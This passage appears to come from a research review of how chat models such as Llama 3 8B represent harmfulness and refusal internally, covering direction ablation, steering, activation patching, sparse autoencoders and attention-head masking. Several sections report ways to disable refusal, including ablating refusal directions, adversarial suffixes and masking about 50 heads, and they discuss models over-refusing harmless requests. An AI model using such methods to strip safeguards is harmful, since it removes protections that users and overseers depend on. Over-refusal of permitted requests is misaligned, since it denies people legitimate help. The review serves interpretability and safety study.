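In all three models, the average scores followed the harmfulness column at the last token of the request and the refusal column at the last template token. The refusal pattern appeared in early layers in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

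The harmless prompts that the models refused came from XSTest. Llama 3 8B, for instance, declined to explain how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy. According to Zhao and colleagues, the model represents this request as harmless at the end of the question but still refuses it. Similar wording can't easily explain the result, because the harmless centre included other XSTest questions. Their wording would pull the refused harmless prompts towards that centre at both positions, but at the last template token these prompts were closer to the refused harmful ones.

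The evidence from harmful prompts that the models answered is harder to interpret. Llama 3 8B refuses almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so Zhao and colleagues added Sorry-Bench, which has unsafe requests in 44 categories, including some that models often answer. For the last token of the request, they could also use blatantly harmful requests that the model had accepted only because the template was missing. The accepted harmful prompts therefore seem to have differed partly between the two positions, and the activations for the blatant ones would naturally be close to the centre of those for refused harmful prompts.

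The scores are also averages, which can hide a lot of overlap. When Zhao and colleagues used the score at the last request token as a detector in Llama 3 8B, it correctly classified 78.5 per cent of refused harmless prompts but only 59.3 per cent of accepted harmful ones, which isn't far above chance. So in this model the position carries information about harmfulness, but the claim that the model "knows" a request is harmful while answering it holds for some requests and fails for many others.

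### Steering with the two directions

Zhao and colleagues used difference-in-means to extract a direction at each of two token positions. The harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones, taken at the last token of the request. The refusal direction is the average for refused prompts minus the average for accepted ones, taken at the last template token. Since the refused prompts were mainly harmful and the accepted ones harmless, the two directions are computed from much the same prompts and differ mainly in token position.

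They then added each vector at a single layer while Llama 3 8B answered harmless requests. The harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where 94 per cent of the replies were refusals. The refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where all of them were. Zhao and colleagues' formulas number an activation by how many layers have already contributed to it, so these figures need no conversion:

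| Result | Model | Layer in the source | Layer in Arditi and colleagues' convention |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful and harmless prompts separate (Li and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 7–12 | 8–13 |
| Harmfulness direction causes most refusals (Zhao and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 9 | 9 |
| Refusal direction causes most refusals (Zhao and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 11 | 11 |
| Chosen refusal vector (Arditi and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 12 | 12 |
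| Probe predicts refusal best (Miao and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 22 or 23 |

The four results for Llama 3 8B all fall between layers 8 and 13, although they come from different templates and different kinds of measurement. The best layer for the probe is about ten layers later, which is consistent with the model computing much of the signal in the first half of the network and keeping it afterwards. A probe can do best late because it can use everything that earlier layers have added, while an added vector can only cause a refusal if enough layers remain to act on it. The peaks are therefore better evidence of where reading and steering are easy than of where the model makes its decision. Layers 9 and 11 are also weak evidence that harmfulness comes first and refusal two layers later, and Zhao and colleagues say that they did not study what different layers do.

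In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. Zhao and colleagues speculate that harmfulness contributes to the decision to refuse but isn't always enough to determine it.

The directions are quite different, at least in Llama 2, where their average cosine similarity was about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of new refused prompts had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted prompts −0.14. The similarity between the directions may differ in Llama 3 8B. A low cosine is also weak evidence of two separate concepts, since a model could encode the same information differently at a word of the request and at a line break in the template.

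### The reply-inversion test

Adding either direction makes the model refuse, so ordinary requests can't show whether the two do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing should lead to opposite answers. They put each request into a sentence about what a user wants, then asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise.

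For a harmless request, the right answer is "No". A direction that makes the model treat the request as harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", a word models often use when they comply, while a direction that only pushes the model towards refusing should leave the answer at "No".

In Qwen2 7B, adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues report consistent results for Llama 3 8B, using a differently worded question.

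This is the paper's best evidence that the two directions have different functions, because it comes from changing activations, not only reading them. But it has a serious weakness, because the published comparison varies both the direction and the tokens it is applied to. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm. When they did the same with the refusal direction in Qwen2, it had almost no effect, so they applied it to all the input tokens, including the template. A vector added just before the reply can directly push the model towards "No", regardless of how it represents the request's harmfulness.

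The failed version is arguably more informative. When both vectors were applied to the request alone, only the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement. This supports a real difference between the two directions, but it may also be that a vector taken from the template works poorly at ordinary words, for reasons unrelated to harm or refusal.

The question's wording also matters, because the models sometimes answered the original request instead of the question. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for a suitable question for each model. Llama 3 8B also opens its refusals with "I cannot", and a push towards "I cannot" may not be a push towards "No". Swapping the meanings of the two answer words could test this. If the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement, the model's answer should follow the new meanings.

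Zhao and colleagues also split harmful requests by type. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. They then subtracted various harmfulness directions to try to make Qwen2 classify requests in this category as harmless. The category's own direction and the one for adult content worked on every request, while the direction for political campaigning worked on 32 per cent and the average over all categories on 52 per cent. Harmfulness directions also differ between categories in Llama 3 8B, more so than in Llama 2. These results would fit a model that represents several kinds of harm separately and then converts them into a largely shared refusal signal. If so, "the harmfulness direction" in Llama 3 8B is an average over related directions, and its exact angle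 depends on which harmful prompts the researchers used.

Zhao and colleagues present their work as an existence proof that harmfulness can be separated from refusal, and they acknowledge that the two could be interleaved in other ways. They also used the activation readings to study jailbroken prompts and models fine-tuned to comply.

### Safety decisions anchored in the template

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined how six chat models, including Llama 3 8B, use the template when it is left in place. This is a less blunt way to test whether refusal depends on the template than deleting it. They hypothesise that whether a model complies depends mostly on information gathered at the template tokens, with too little attention to the request itself at that point. They call this template-anchored safety alignment.

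They started with attention. For each head, they added up the weights that the final token assigns to the tokens of the request, and did the same for the template. Then they compared harmful prompts from JailbreakBench with harmless prompts of the same length. If α is a head's average total weight on a region *R*, the shift is

$$\delta_R = \alpha_R(\text{harmful}) - \alpha_R(\text{harmless})$$

A head that puts 30 per cent of its attention on the template for harmless prompts and 55 per cent for harmful ones has a template shift of 0.25. The hypothesis doesn't require most heads to behave this way. Leong and colleagues found a long tail of heads with large positive shifts towards the template, and they illustrate the pattern with head 21 of the seventeenth layer in Llama 3 8B. Matching the lengths of the harmful and harmless prompts was a sensible precaution, because a longer request could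 attract more attention just by having more tokens. But an attention weight shows only where a head takes information from, not what the information is or whether it changes the reply.

Activation patching tests the second point. Leong and colleagues ran a model on a harmful prompt and replaced some of its activations with those from a harmless prompt. They measured the effect on the probability *P* that the model complies:

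$$\text{indirect effect} = P(\text{comply} \mid \text{harmful prompt, patched}) - P(\text{comply} \mid \text{harmful prompt})$$

Across the models tested, patching activations from the template region increased compliance much more than patching those from the request. Changing only the template region while a model wrote its reply also made it comply with harmful requests.

This makes it very likely that the refusal signal passes through the template tokens, but it is weaker evidence that the decision to refuse is computed there. The template region includes the final token, from which the model predicts the first word of its reply. Any decision must eventually reach that token, so replacing activations there can stop a refusal wherever it was computed. By the later layers, the template may also already hold the information the model needs from the request, in which case patching the request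 would be too late to change the reply. Patching one template token at a time, at one layer at a time, would better distinguish where the decision is computed from where it only passes through.

Leong and colleagues describe the information in the template as harmfulness and train harmfulness probes there. Zhao and colleagues say their findings support the template-anchoring hypothesis, but they conclude that the last template token mainly encodes refusal. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because probes trained on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts could be detecting either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues' test is better designed on this point because it uses prompts where the two properties diverge.

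### What the end-of-turn vector encodes

Arditi and colleagues took their direction from the last token of the template in nine of their thirteen models, but in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B their selection procedure chose position −5, the end-of-turn marker. Zhao and colleagues' description of the direction as taken from the end of the template is therefore accurate for most of the models, but not for these two. The end-of-turn marker comes right after the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness, and four tokens before the position where they found refusal.

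The refusals that the vector causes can't settle which of the two it encodes, because adding Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction causes them too.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the clustering at each token from just before the end of the request to the end of the template, averaging the scores over layers 9 to 20. Only the last token of the request met both conditions for harmfulness in all three models. They also extracted a direction from each position by comparing harmful and harmless prompts, and tested these directions in the reply-inversion task. In Llama 3 8B, the direction from the last token of the request was the best at making harmless requests seem harmful. A direction from the end-of-turn marker is therefore probably a less pure measure of harmfulness than one taken one token earlier. It isn't necessarily a pure measure of refusal, though, because a position that encodes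 both harmfulness and refusal can also fail the clustering test.

Probe results from Miao and colleagues support this. They compared the last template token of Llama 3.1 8B with the end of the user's turn, which is probably the end-of-turn marker. In early and middle layers, refusal was about equally readable at both, with a slight advantage at the end of the user's turn. From layer 15 onwards, it was always more readable at the last template token, and the difference grew with depth. At layer 22, the AUC was 0.998 at the last template token and 0.988 at the end of the user's turn. Arditi and colleagues took their vector at layer 12, before the last template token gains its advantage. If Llama 3 8B resembles Llama 3.1 8B in this, that would help explain how the end-of-turn marker could be selected.

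The vector probably mixes harmfulness with an early refusal signal, in unknown proportions. One could estimate the proportions using the harmless XSTest questions that Llama 3 8B refuses, by measuring how far their layer 12 activations at the end-of-turn marker extend along the vector. The question about strangling options, for example, should score about as high as a request for malware if the vector mostly tracks refusal, but as low as other questions about investing if it mostly tracks harm.

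## Searches for further directions

A difference-in-means search returns one vector for each pair of prompt sets, so it can't show how many directions refusal involves. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ on average by 3 along one direction and by 4 along another at right angles to it. The difference-in-means vector is (3, 4), and ablating it removes both differences at the layer and token it came from. Ablating one direction is always enough to make two averages equal. To find out whether refusal occupies more than one dimension, researchers have searched for directions by optimisation, compared different kinds of refusal and broken activations down into smaller features.

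### Finding directions by gradient descent

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, began with two properties that a refusal direction should have:

- Monotonic scaling: the more of the direction they add to the activations, the more likely the model is to refuse.
- Surgical ablation: removing the direction makes the model answer harmful prompts that it used to refuse, but leaves its behaviour on harmless prompts unchanged.

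They turned these properties into a loss, a number that falls as a candidate direction *r* gets closer to having both:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablation}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{addition}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The ablation, addition and retain terms correspond to Arditi and colleagues' bypass, induce and KL scores, but they cover a target reply of about 30 tokens, not just the first token. The search starts from a random vector and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the loss, while the model's weights stay fixed.

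Wollschläger and colleagues used the older difference-in-means direction to generate the target replies, ablating it to produce harmful answers and adding it to produce refusals. The search therefore favours directions that reproduce its effects. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may hide fully distinct mechanisms.

For Llama 3 8B, the two methods compare as follows, with attack success measured on JailbreakBench:

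| Llama 3 8B | Unaltered | Difference-in-means | Gradient descent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack success, direction ablated | 2.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Attack success, direction subtracted | 2.9% | 74.1% | 79.0% |
| TruthfulQA score, direction ablated | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| MMLU score, direction ablated | 58.1 | 55.5 | 58.2 |

Ablating the optimised direction removes refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, but it lowers the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points instead of 4.1. Much of the 4.1-point drop may therefore come from other things that the difference-in-means vector picks up, not from refusal itself.

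Wollschläger and colleagues also varied the weights of the loss terms on Llama 3 8B. Attack success stayed above 80 per cent over a wide range of weights, but ablating a direction optimised only to cause refusal gave about 20 per cent. A direction can therefore be good at causing refusal even if the model does not depend on it to refuse.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They look for *N* vectors *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, each of length one and all at right angles to each other, such that every non-negative combination of them has the two refusal properties:

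$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* defines a concept cone as the region formed by combining *N* basis vectors with non-negative coefficients. With *N* = 2, the cone is a quarter of a plane, bounded by *b*₁ and *b*₂. The coefficients can't be negative because subtracting one refusal vector from another could cancel their effects. At each training step, the search computes the loss for the basis vectors and for random directions between them.

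To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and ablated each one. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models they studied, including Llama 3 8B. This does not mean there are five mechanisms, because their definition sets no minimum success rate and the weakest directions become less effective as the dimension grows. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the decline becomes marked at five dimensions. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models support larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams have more dimensions.

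A cone could still form around one dominant direction. Suppose refusal depends on a single direction *r̂* that runs through the middle of a five-dimensional cone. Each basis vector then has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with *r̂*, and ablating it removes only a fifth of the signal along *r̂*. Refusal may have a threshold, so losing a fifth of the signal could be enough to stop it on some prompts. If refusal instead fell in proportion to the signal, directions at the edge of the cone would hardly work. Wollschläger and colleagues observe that the basis vectors tend to degrade first, which is expected if the middle of the cone matters most.

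A test on Gemma 2 2B gives some evidence that the directions have different effects. For each prompt, Wollschläger and colleagues tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most successful reply, then compared this with repeatedly sampling replies under a single direction. With few attempts, varying the direction worked better, so the most effective direction seems to vary between prompts. With many attempts, the randomness of the replies mattered more than the choice of direction.

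### Why perpendicular directions can interact

If two directions are perpendicular, removing one from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged. The removal can still change that component in later layers, because those layers can carry information from one direction to the other.

Ablating one direction can change a later activation's value along another, even when the two are perpendicular. For example, if an activation is (4, 1) and the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, the result is (4, 3). If a researcher ablates the first direction beforehand, the activation is (0, 1) and the next layer adds nothing, so the second number stays at 1 instead of rising to 3.

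Wollschläger and colleagues found such an effect in Gemma 2 2B. They optimised a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, but ablating either one still reduced the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition. Two directions *r* and *v* are representationally independent if, at every layer *l* considered,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, r\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } v}, r\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } r}, v\big)$$

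This means that ablating one direction doesn't change how strongly the activations point along the other. The search can only approximate this condition, by penalising any change over the first 90 per cent of the layers.

They found several directions that roughly meet the condition and weaken refusal more than random vectors do, though each new direction tends to have a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together steadily raised the attack success rate, and ablating four or more raised it above the rate for the single difference-in-means direction. Ablating difference-in-means directions from several layers together brought no such gain, which suggests that the increase didn't come simply from removing more dimensions.

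A direction found by optimisation might lie in a part of activation space that ordinary inputs never reach. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues trained adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36 per cent of the time. This shows that text can move activations along the direction. It is weaker evidence that the direction caused the jailbreaks, because the suffixes were also trained to make the model begin with an agreeable reply. Ablating the direction itself had a similar success rate, well below the 53 to 80 per cent for difference-in-means directions across the seven models.

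Wollschläger and colleagues cite concurrent work by Pan and colleagues, *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025), which also found several independent refusal directions while studying how safety fine-tuning shifts a model's representations.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares eleven sets of prompts. Some sets contain prompts that call for refusal on safety grounds, such as requests for hate speech. Others contain prompts that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person with a body and a past. For each set, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector from 32 of its prompts and 32 ordinary ones.

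In Gemma 2 9B, the vectors for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for general safety and for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. Sampling noise doesn't explain the gap, because fresh samples from the same category gave vectors with an average similarity above 0.95. But the vector for incomplete requests may reflect their brevity or vagueness rather than a separate mechanism of refusal.

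The researchers then steered Llama 3 8B along each vector and, in a separate experiment, ablated each one:

| Prompts that gave the direction | "Should refuse" prompts refused after steering | Harmless prompts refused after steering | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Help with crimes | 100% | 100% | 39.1% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% | 19.1% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 100% | 100% | 19.5% |
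| No determinate answer | 97% | 93% | 22.3% |
| Abilities the model lacks | 92% | 90% | 14.5% |
| Treating the model as a person | 88% | 85% | 19.5% |
| Incomplete requests | 65% | 70% | 17.6% |

Before steering, both refusal rates were 50 per cent by design. The paper concludes that all the directions act like a single control knob, which makes the model refuse more of everything. At these strengths, though, most directions make the model refuse nearly every prompt, so the table would not show any difference between them. Weaker steering of Gemma 2 9B is more informative. The crime direction at strength 30 produced refusal rates of 98 per cent for harmful prompts and 66 per cent for harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person needed strength 60 to produce almost the same trade-off, with rates of 100 and 66 per cent.

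The wording of the refusals did change. A model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied to a question about stealing money by claiming not to understand it. The effect was stronger in Gemma than in Llama. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its own limitations in every refusal. In Llama 3 8B, the most common justification under the corresponding direction was safety, at 48 per cent.

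### How far ablation of one category transfers

The ablation figures in the table are low, which could mean that each kind of refusal has its own mechanism. The paper contrasts them with a figure of 69.5 per cent for a direction it describes as made from all eleven sets. According to its detailed results, however, this figure comes from the best of five runs of a different method, which selects short questions that the model clearly refuses. Five directions made by drawing three prompts from each set removed 37.9 per cent of refusals on average, slightly less than the crime direction alone.

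Another result in the same appendix is evidence against separate mechanisms. A direction from 32 filtered prompts in a single safety dataset, WildGuardMix, removed 60.5 per cent of refusals, compared with 14.1 per cent for the ordinary vector from that dataset. The choice of prompts within a dataset can therefore matter more than the variety of categories, and some of the poor transfer between categories may be due to vectors that capture refusal badly.

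The researchers also ablated one safety-derived direction in Llama 3 8B and checked which refusals remained. The model refused 2 per cent of hate speech requests, but 49 per cent of requests with no determinate answer and 40 per cent of those that treat it as a person. This is consistent with a separate mechanism for refusals unrelated to harm, but other categories fit less well. The model refused only 11 per cent of incomplete requests, and it still refused 43 per cent of one set of safety requests. The researchers chose these prompts because Gemma refused them, so Llama might have answered some of them even without the ablation.

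### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal offers another test of whether one direction is enough. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as classifying the sentiment of a question about killing someone. They compared two directions that both start from harmless prompts the model answered, one leading to harmless prompts it refused and the other to harmful prompts it refused.

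They conclude that harmful requests share one refusal direction across tasks, whereas over-refusal has a different direction for each task. At layer 12, activations clustered by task, and the over-refused prompts lay inside these clusters rather than with the refused harmful prompts. In a wider comparison of twelve tasks, the best single direction captured 79.7 per cent of the set of harmful-refusal directions but only 46.9 per cent of the over-refusal set.

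That 33-point gap shrank to 4 points in Qwen 2.5 7B and 6 in Gemma 3 4B, and Maskey and colleagues claim the over-refusal result firmly only for Llama. Even in Llama, noise may account for some of the gap. In five of the six tasks that produced more than a handful of over-refusals, the model over-refused between 11 and 18 prompts. Directions averaged over so few prompts are imprecise in 4,096 dimensions, which makes them look more varied than they are.

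Ablating the harmful-refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 65 to 20 per cent and over-refusals from 55 to 25 per cent, so the direction contributes substantially to both. Steering each task separately eliminated over-refusals but also reduced refusals of harmful prompts to 30 per cent, so neither intervention affected over-refusal alone.

The angle between the two directions varies widely between models. In Maskey and colleagues' wider comparison, the directions had a cosine of 0.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports only about 0.10 for a similar pair in Gemma 2 9B. If the activations at the end of the template held only a decision to refuse, both subtractions should give nearly the same direction in every model. The positive cosine in Llama 3.1 8B fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that over-refused prompts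 move towards refused harmful ones at that position, but it does not rule out other differences.

### Sparse autoencoders

A difference-in-means vector blends everything that separates two groups of prompts. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo such blending. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0,\ \text{most } z_j = 0$$

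Each *d*ⱼ is a fixed feature direction, and *z*ⱼ is the strength of that feature in the current activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features. Researchers can check whether two kinds of refusal activate the same features, even if their overall vectors point in different directions.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* scores each feature by the share of refused harmful prompts on which it is active, minus the share of answered harmless prompts on which it is active. For each category, it averages the directions of the ten highest-scoring features and steers the model with the result. This again increased refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts, while bundles of random features had much weaker and less regular effects.

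The results for Llama are less clear. The bundle for help with crimes made the model refuse 98 per cent of harmless prompts but only 59 per cent of harmful ones, which is not how refusal normally works. Also, others had trained the autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the paper lists the steered model as Llama 3 8B. Features learned from one model may not match the activations of another.

From the Gemma results, the paper infers a core of features common to all kinds of refusal and a tail of specialised ones. At layer 20, 893 features appeared in the top 1,000 for all eleven categories. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the categories used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison. Also, only a few features are active at any one token, so fewer than 1,000 may have distinguished a category's prompts from the harmless ones. Features tied at a score of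 zero would then fill the rest of each list, and these could easily be the same ones every time.

The features' meanings are also uncertain. A language model labelled each feature from the prompts that activated it most, and the label could change with the dataset. The labelling model described one feature as "Malware and doxxing requests" on crime prompts and as requests with missing input on the combined data.

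Two other studies, as summarised in the paper, bear on the same question. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo and colleagues, 2025) found separate sets of features for harm and refusal, which fits the separation Zhao and colleagues found with other methods. Prakash and colleagues (2026) found possible backup features for refusal, which stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier refusal features.

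### What a random direction should be compared with

A feature may have a sensible label and measurably affect refusal even when the effect doesn't depend on what the feature represents. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, encountered this problem in three Qwen3.5 base models. They used sparse autoencoders to find a feature associated with sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), and added its direction to the activations while fine-tuning each model on sycophantic replies. The added direction was meant to supply the sycophancy so that the weights would learn less of it. They stopped adding the direction before running any tests.

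In the largest model, the sycophancy rate was 53.5 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Refusal of harmful requests rose by 1.7 points, or about five of 296 requests. In the smallest model, refusal fell by 7.1 points. Wang and colleagues report that random directions could match or exceed the refusal gains from the sycophancy feature, so they don't treat lower sycophancy as evidence of stronger refusal. They found larger refusal gains when users pressed the model to comply, but these came from selected training runs.

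For a fair comparison, the random directions need the same length, layer and training data as the chosen one, and researchers have to compare their effects on refusal itself. Wang and colleagues used three random features from the same autoencoder, which is a better control than arbitrary vectors because the model's activations vary along such features. Length matters most when researchers add a direction, because an arbitrary vector moves the activation just as far as a refusal vector of the same length, whereas ablating an arbitrary vector removes very little. If several random features raise refusal as much as the chosen feature does, the chosen feature's label doesn't explain the effect.

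### How one direction can control several signals

One direction can control refusal even if several contribute to it. For example, a model might add up three signals and refuse if the total exceeds 6. On a harmful request, the signals are 5, 3 and 2. Removing the largest leaves 5, so the model complies. Removing either of the others leaves 7 or 8, so it still refuses, but removing both leaves 5 and it complies. On a harmless request where all three signals are zero, adding 7 to any one of them causes a refusal. An experimenter could truthfully report that one direction switches refusal off and on, although three contribute to it. In the Gemma 2 2B results, independent directions are similarly weak alone but effective together.

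A difference-in-means vector can also mix several signals. Ablating the (3, 4) vector in the example removes the average difference along both directions but can leave signals in individual prompts. A prompt with activation (5, 0) becomes (3.2, −2.4) and keeps most of its signal along the first direction. After ablation, the model should therefore still refuse prompts that depend mainly on one signal more often than it refuses typical ones.

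The log-odds of a refusal could separate these possibilities better than success rates, which hid differences in the layer-skipping replication. Suppose ablating one direction lowers the log-odds by 4 and ablating another lowers them by 3. If the directions contribute separately, ablating both should lower the log-odds by about 7. If both belong to the same pathway, the combined drop should be closer to 4. A drop well above 7 would suggest that each direction can partly compensate when the other is ablated. As a control, researchers could ablate an equal number of directions that separate unrelated kinds of prompt.

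The category results suggest testing whether hate speech and unanswerable questions trigger separate mechanisms. If they do, ablating each direction should mainly stop refusals in its own category, and different attention heads or MLP layers should write the two directions.

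## Attribution to attention heads, MLP layers and neurons

If refusal depends on a direction in the residual stream, some attention heads or MLP layers must write that direction. Researchers have traced refusal to different components: a few dozen heads in the middle and upper layers, the MLP weights of layers 8 to 11, and neurons that are most common at layers 12 to 16. They studied different models, which explains some of the disagreement, and used different tests of whether a component is important.

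### Two ways to score a component

One test, direct feature attribution (projection for short), measures how much a component writes along the refusal direction *r̂*. It also works for single MLP neurons. Each neuron writes along a fixed vector *w*, scaled by an amount *a* that depends on the input, so its score is *a*(*r̂*·*w*).

In the other test, researchers change the component's output and observe the result. They can set the output to zero, scale it, or replace it with the output from a different prompt.

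The two tests can rank the same components in opposite orders. Suppose a model refuses whenever the total along *r̂* exceeds 1. On a harmful request, an early head notices the harmful word and writes a marker in some other direction. A late head and a late MLP layer both read this marker, and they write 2 and 3 along *r̂*:

| Component | Writes along *r̂* | Total if a researcher removes it | Reply |
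|---|---:|---:|---|
| Early head | 0 | 0 | Complies |
| Late head | 2 | 3 | Refuses |
| Late MLP layer | 3 | 2 | Refuses |

Projection ranks the MLP layer first and attributes none of the refusal signal to the early head. Removal makes the early head look essential and the other two components look irrelevant, because either of those two can cause a refusal without the other. Both results are correct, but only projection measures which component writes the refusal signal.

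### How few heads?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, argue that refusal depends on a small set of heads. They tested this in four chat models, including Llama 3 8B. For each of 50 AdvBench requests, they scored every head by projecting its output at the last token onto Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction and taking the absolute value. They then masked the highest-scoring heads and had Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's safety classifier, judge the replies.

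Masking a moderate number of heads made the models give many more harmful replies. With 50 heads masked, about 5 per cent of the total, Llama 3 8B gave a detailed answer to a request it had previously refused. Replies became very short or incoherent at around 200 masked heads, so the method is of little use beyond that point. In Llama 2 7B, the same heads scored highly across requests, and most of them were in the middle and upper layers. The other models showed similar trends.

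This result follows partly from the method. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that removing the direction stops refusals, so removing the heads that write most of it should also weaken refusals. The new finding is how few heads need to be masked. If all 1,024 heads contributed equally, masking 50 would remove only about 5 per cent of what they write along the direction, which would probably change little.

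Because the score uses an absolute value, a head that writes strongly against the refusal direction scores as highly as one that writes strongly along it, even though masking the former should make refusal more likely. Huang and colleagues also chose the heads separately for each request, so masking one fixed set of 50 might have a smaller effect.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier search by Zhou and colleagues found safety heads mainly in early layers. Both findings could be right, because the methods select for different things. Scoring heads by the damage caused by removing them would tend to pick out early heads, since later components depend on them, whereas projection picks out the heads that write the final signal.

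Huang and colleagues also tried to spread refusal across more heads. They fine-tuned each model on its own replies to harmful requests while randomly switching off half of its heads, and on harmless requests with all heads active. Afterwards, the share of harmful replies rose much more slowly as they masked more heads. In Llama 3 8B, refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful hardly changed, going from 62.6 to 60.2 per cent. The slower rise in harmful replies suggests that refusal is concentrated in a few heads because of training, and that the architecture doesn't require it. But the extra training on refusals may also have strengthened the signal in every head, so that stopping refusal would take more masking even if the signal were no more evenly spread.

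### From the harmful word to the refusal

Projection alone doesn't explain how a late head writes a refusal signal. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) tried to trace the whole path in six chat models, including Llama 3 8B. They used 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as requests to explain how to make a bomb and how to make a model.

They first looked for detection heads, which attend more to the word when it is harmful. Their score for each head was similar to Leong and colleagues' measure of attention shifts, but it covered only the one word that differs instead of a whole region of the prompt. The highest-scoring heads were mainly in the early and middle layers.

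They then looked for refusal heads and safety neurons by projecting onto a refusal direction. To compute this direction, which differs from the one Arditi and colleagues used, they averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of the model's replies and subtracted the average for neutral prompts from the average for harmful ones. The direction therefore contrasts writing a refusal with writing instructions, so a head that merely helps to produce apologetic prose could score well on it.

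According to Chu and colleagues, detection heads detect harm, safety neurons strengthen and carry the signal, and refusal heads in late layers turn it into a refusal. To test this, they zeroed the detection heads and measured how much the refusal heads wrote along the refusal direction. This amount fell sharply, and zeroing the safety neurons reduced it even more. Zeroing the same number of random components had little effect.

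Zeroing a head removes everything it writes, including output that has nothing to do with harm. Chu and colleagues therefore also ran a more precise test, in which they replaced the detection heads' output on a harmful prompt with their output on the matching neutral prompt. They report how much of the difference between the two prompts this explains. For example, if the refusal heads write 10 along the direction for the harmful prompt and 4 for the neutral one, and the replacement lowers the 10 to 8, it explains a third of the difference. They also made the opposite replacement, putting the harmful output into the neutral run:

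| Model | Neutral output put into the harmful run | Harmful output put into the neutral run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

In Llama 3 8B, unlike the other models, the refusal heads wrote almost as much as before when the detection heads' output was replaced with output from a harmless prompt. Chu and colleagues suggest that the model's path from detection to refusal may be more diffuse or may partly bypass these heads. The difference between harmful and neutral prompts was also much smaller in Llama 3 8B, so its percentages are probably less precise.

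The replacement test casts doubt on the zeroing result for Llama 3 8B. If replacing the detection heads' output with harmless output barely affects the refusal heads, but zeroing it affects them a lot, the effect of zeroing probably comes mostly from losing information that is present for both kinds of prompt. In all six models, putting the harmful output into a neutral run had a larger effect than the reverse. The detection heads can thus start a refusal signal more easily than removing their output can stop one, which would make sense if other components also detect harm.

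The detection heads still matter for behaviour in Llama 3 8B. When Chu and colleagues doubled the output of the top 3 per cent, or about 31 heads, the share of safe replies to prompts with adversarial suffixes rose from 72 to 97 per cent. Doubling the output of the refusal heads instead raised it to 92 per cent. The unaltered model's rate varies between 72 and 84 per cent across their tests. That variation is too small to explain either increase, but it could explain the 5-point difference between the two kinds of head.

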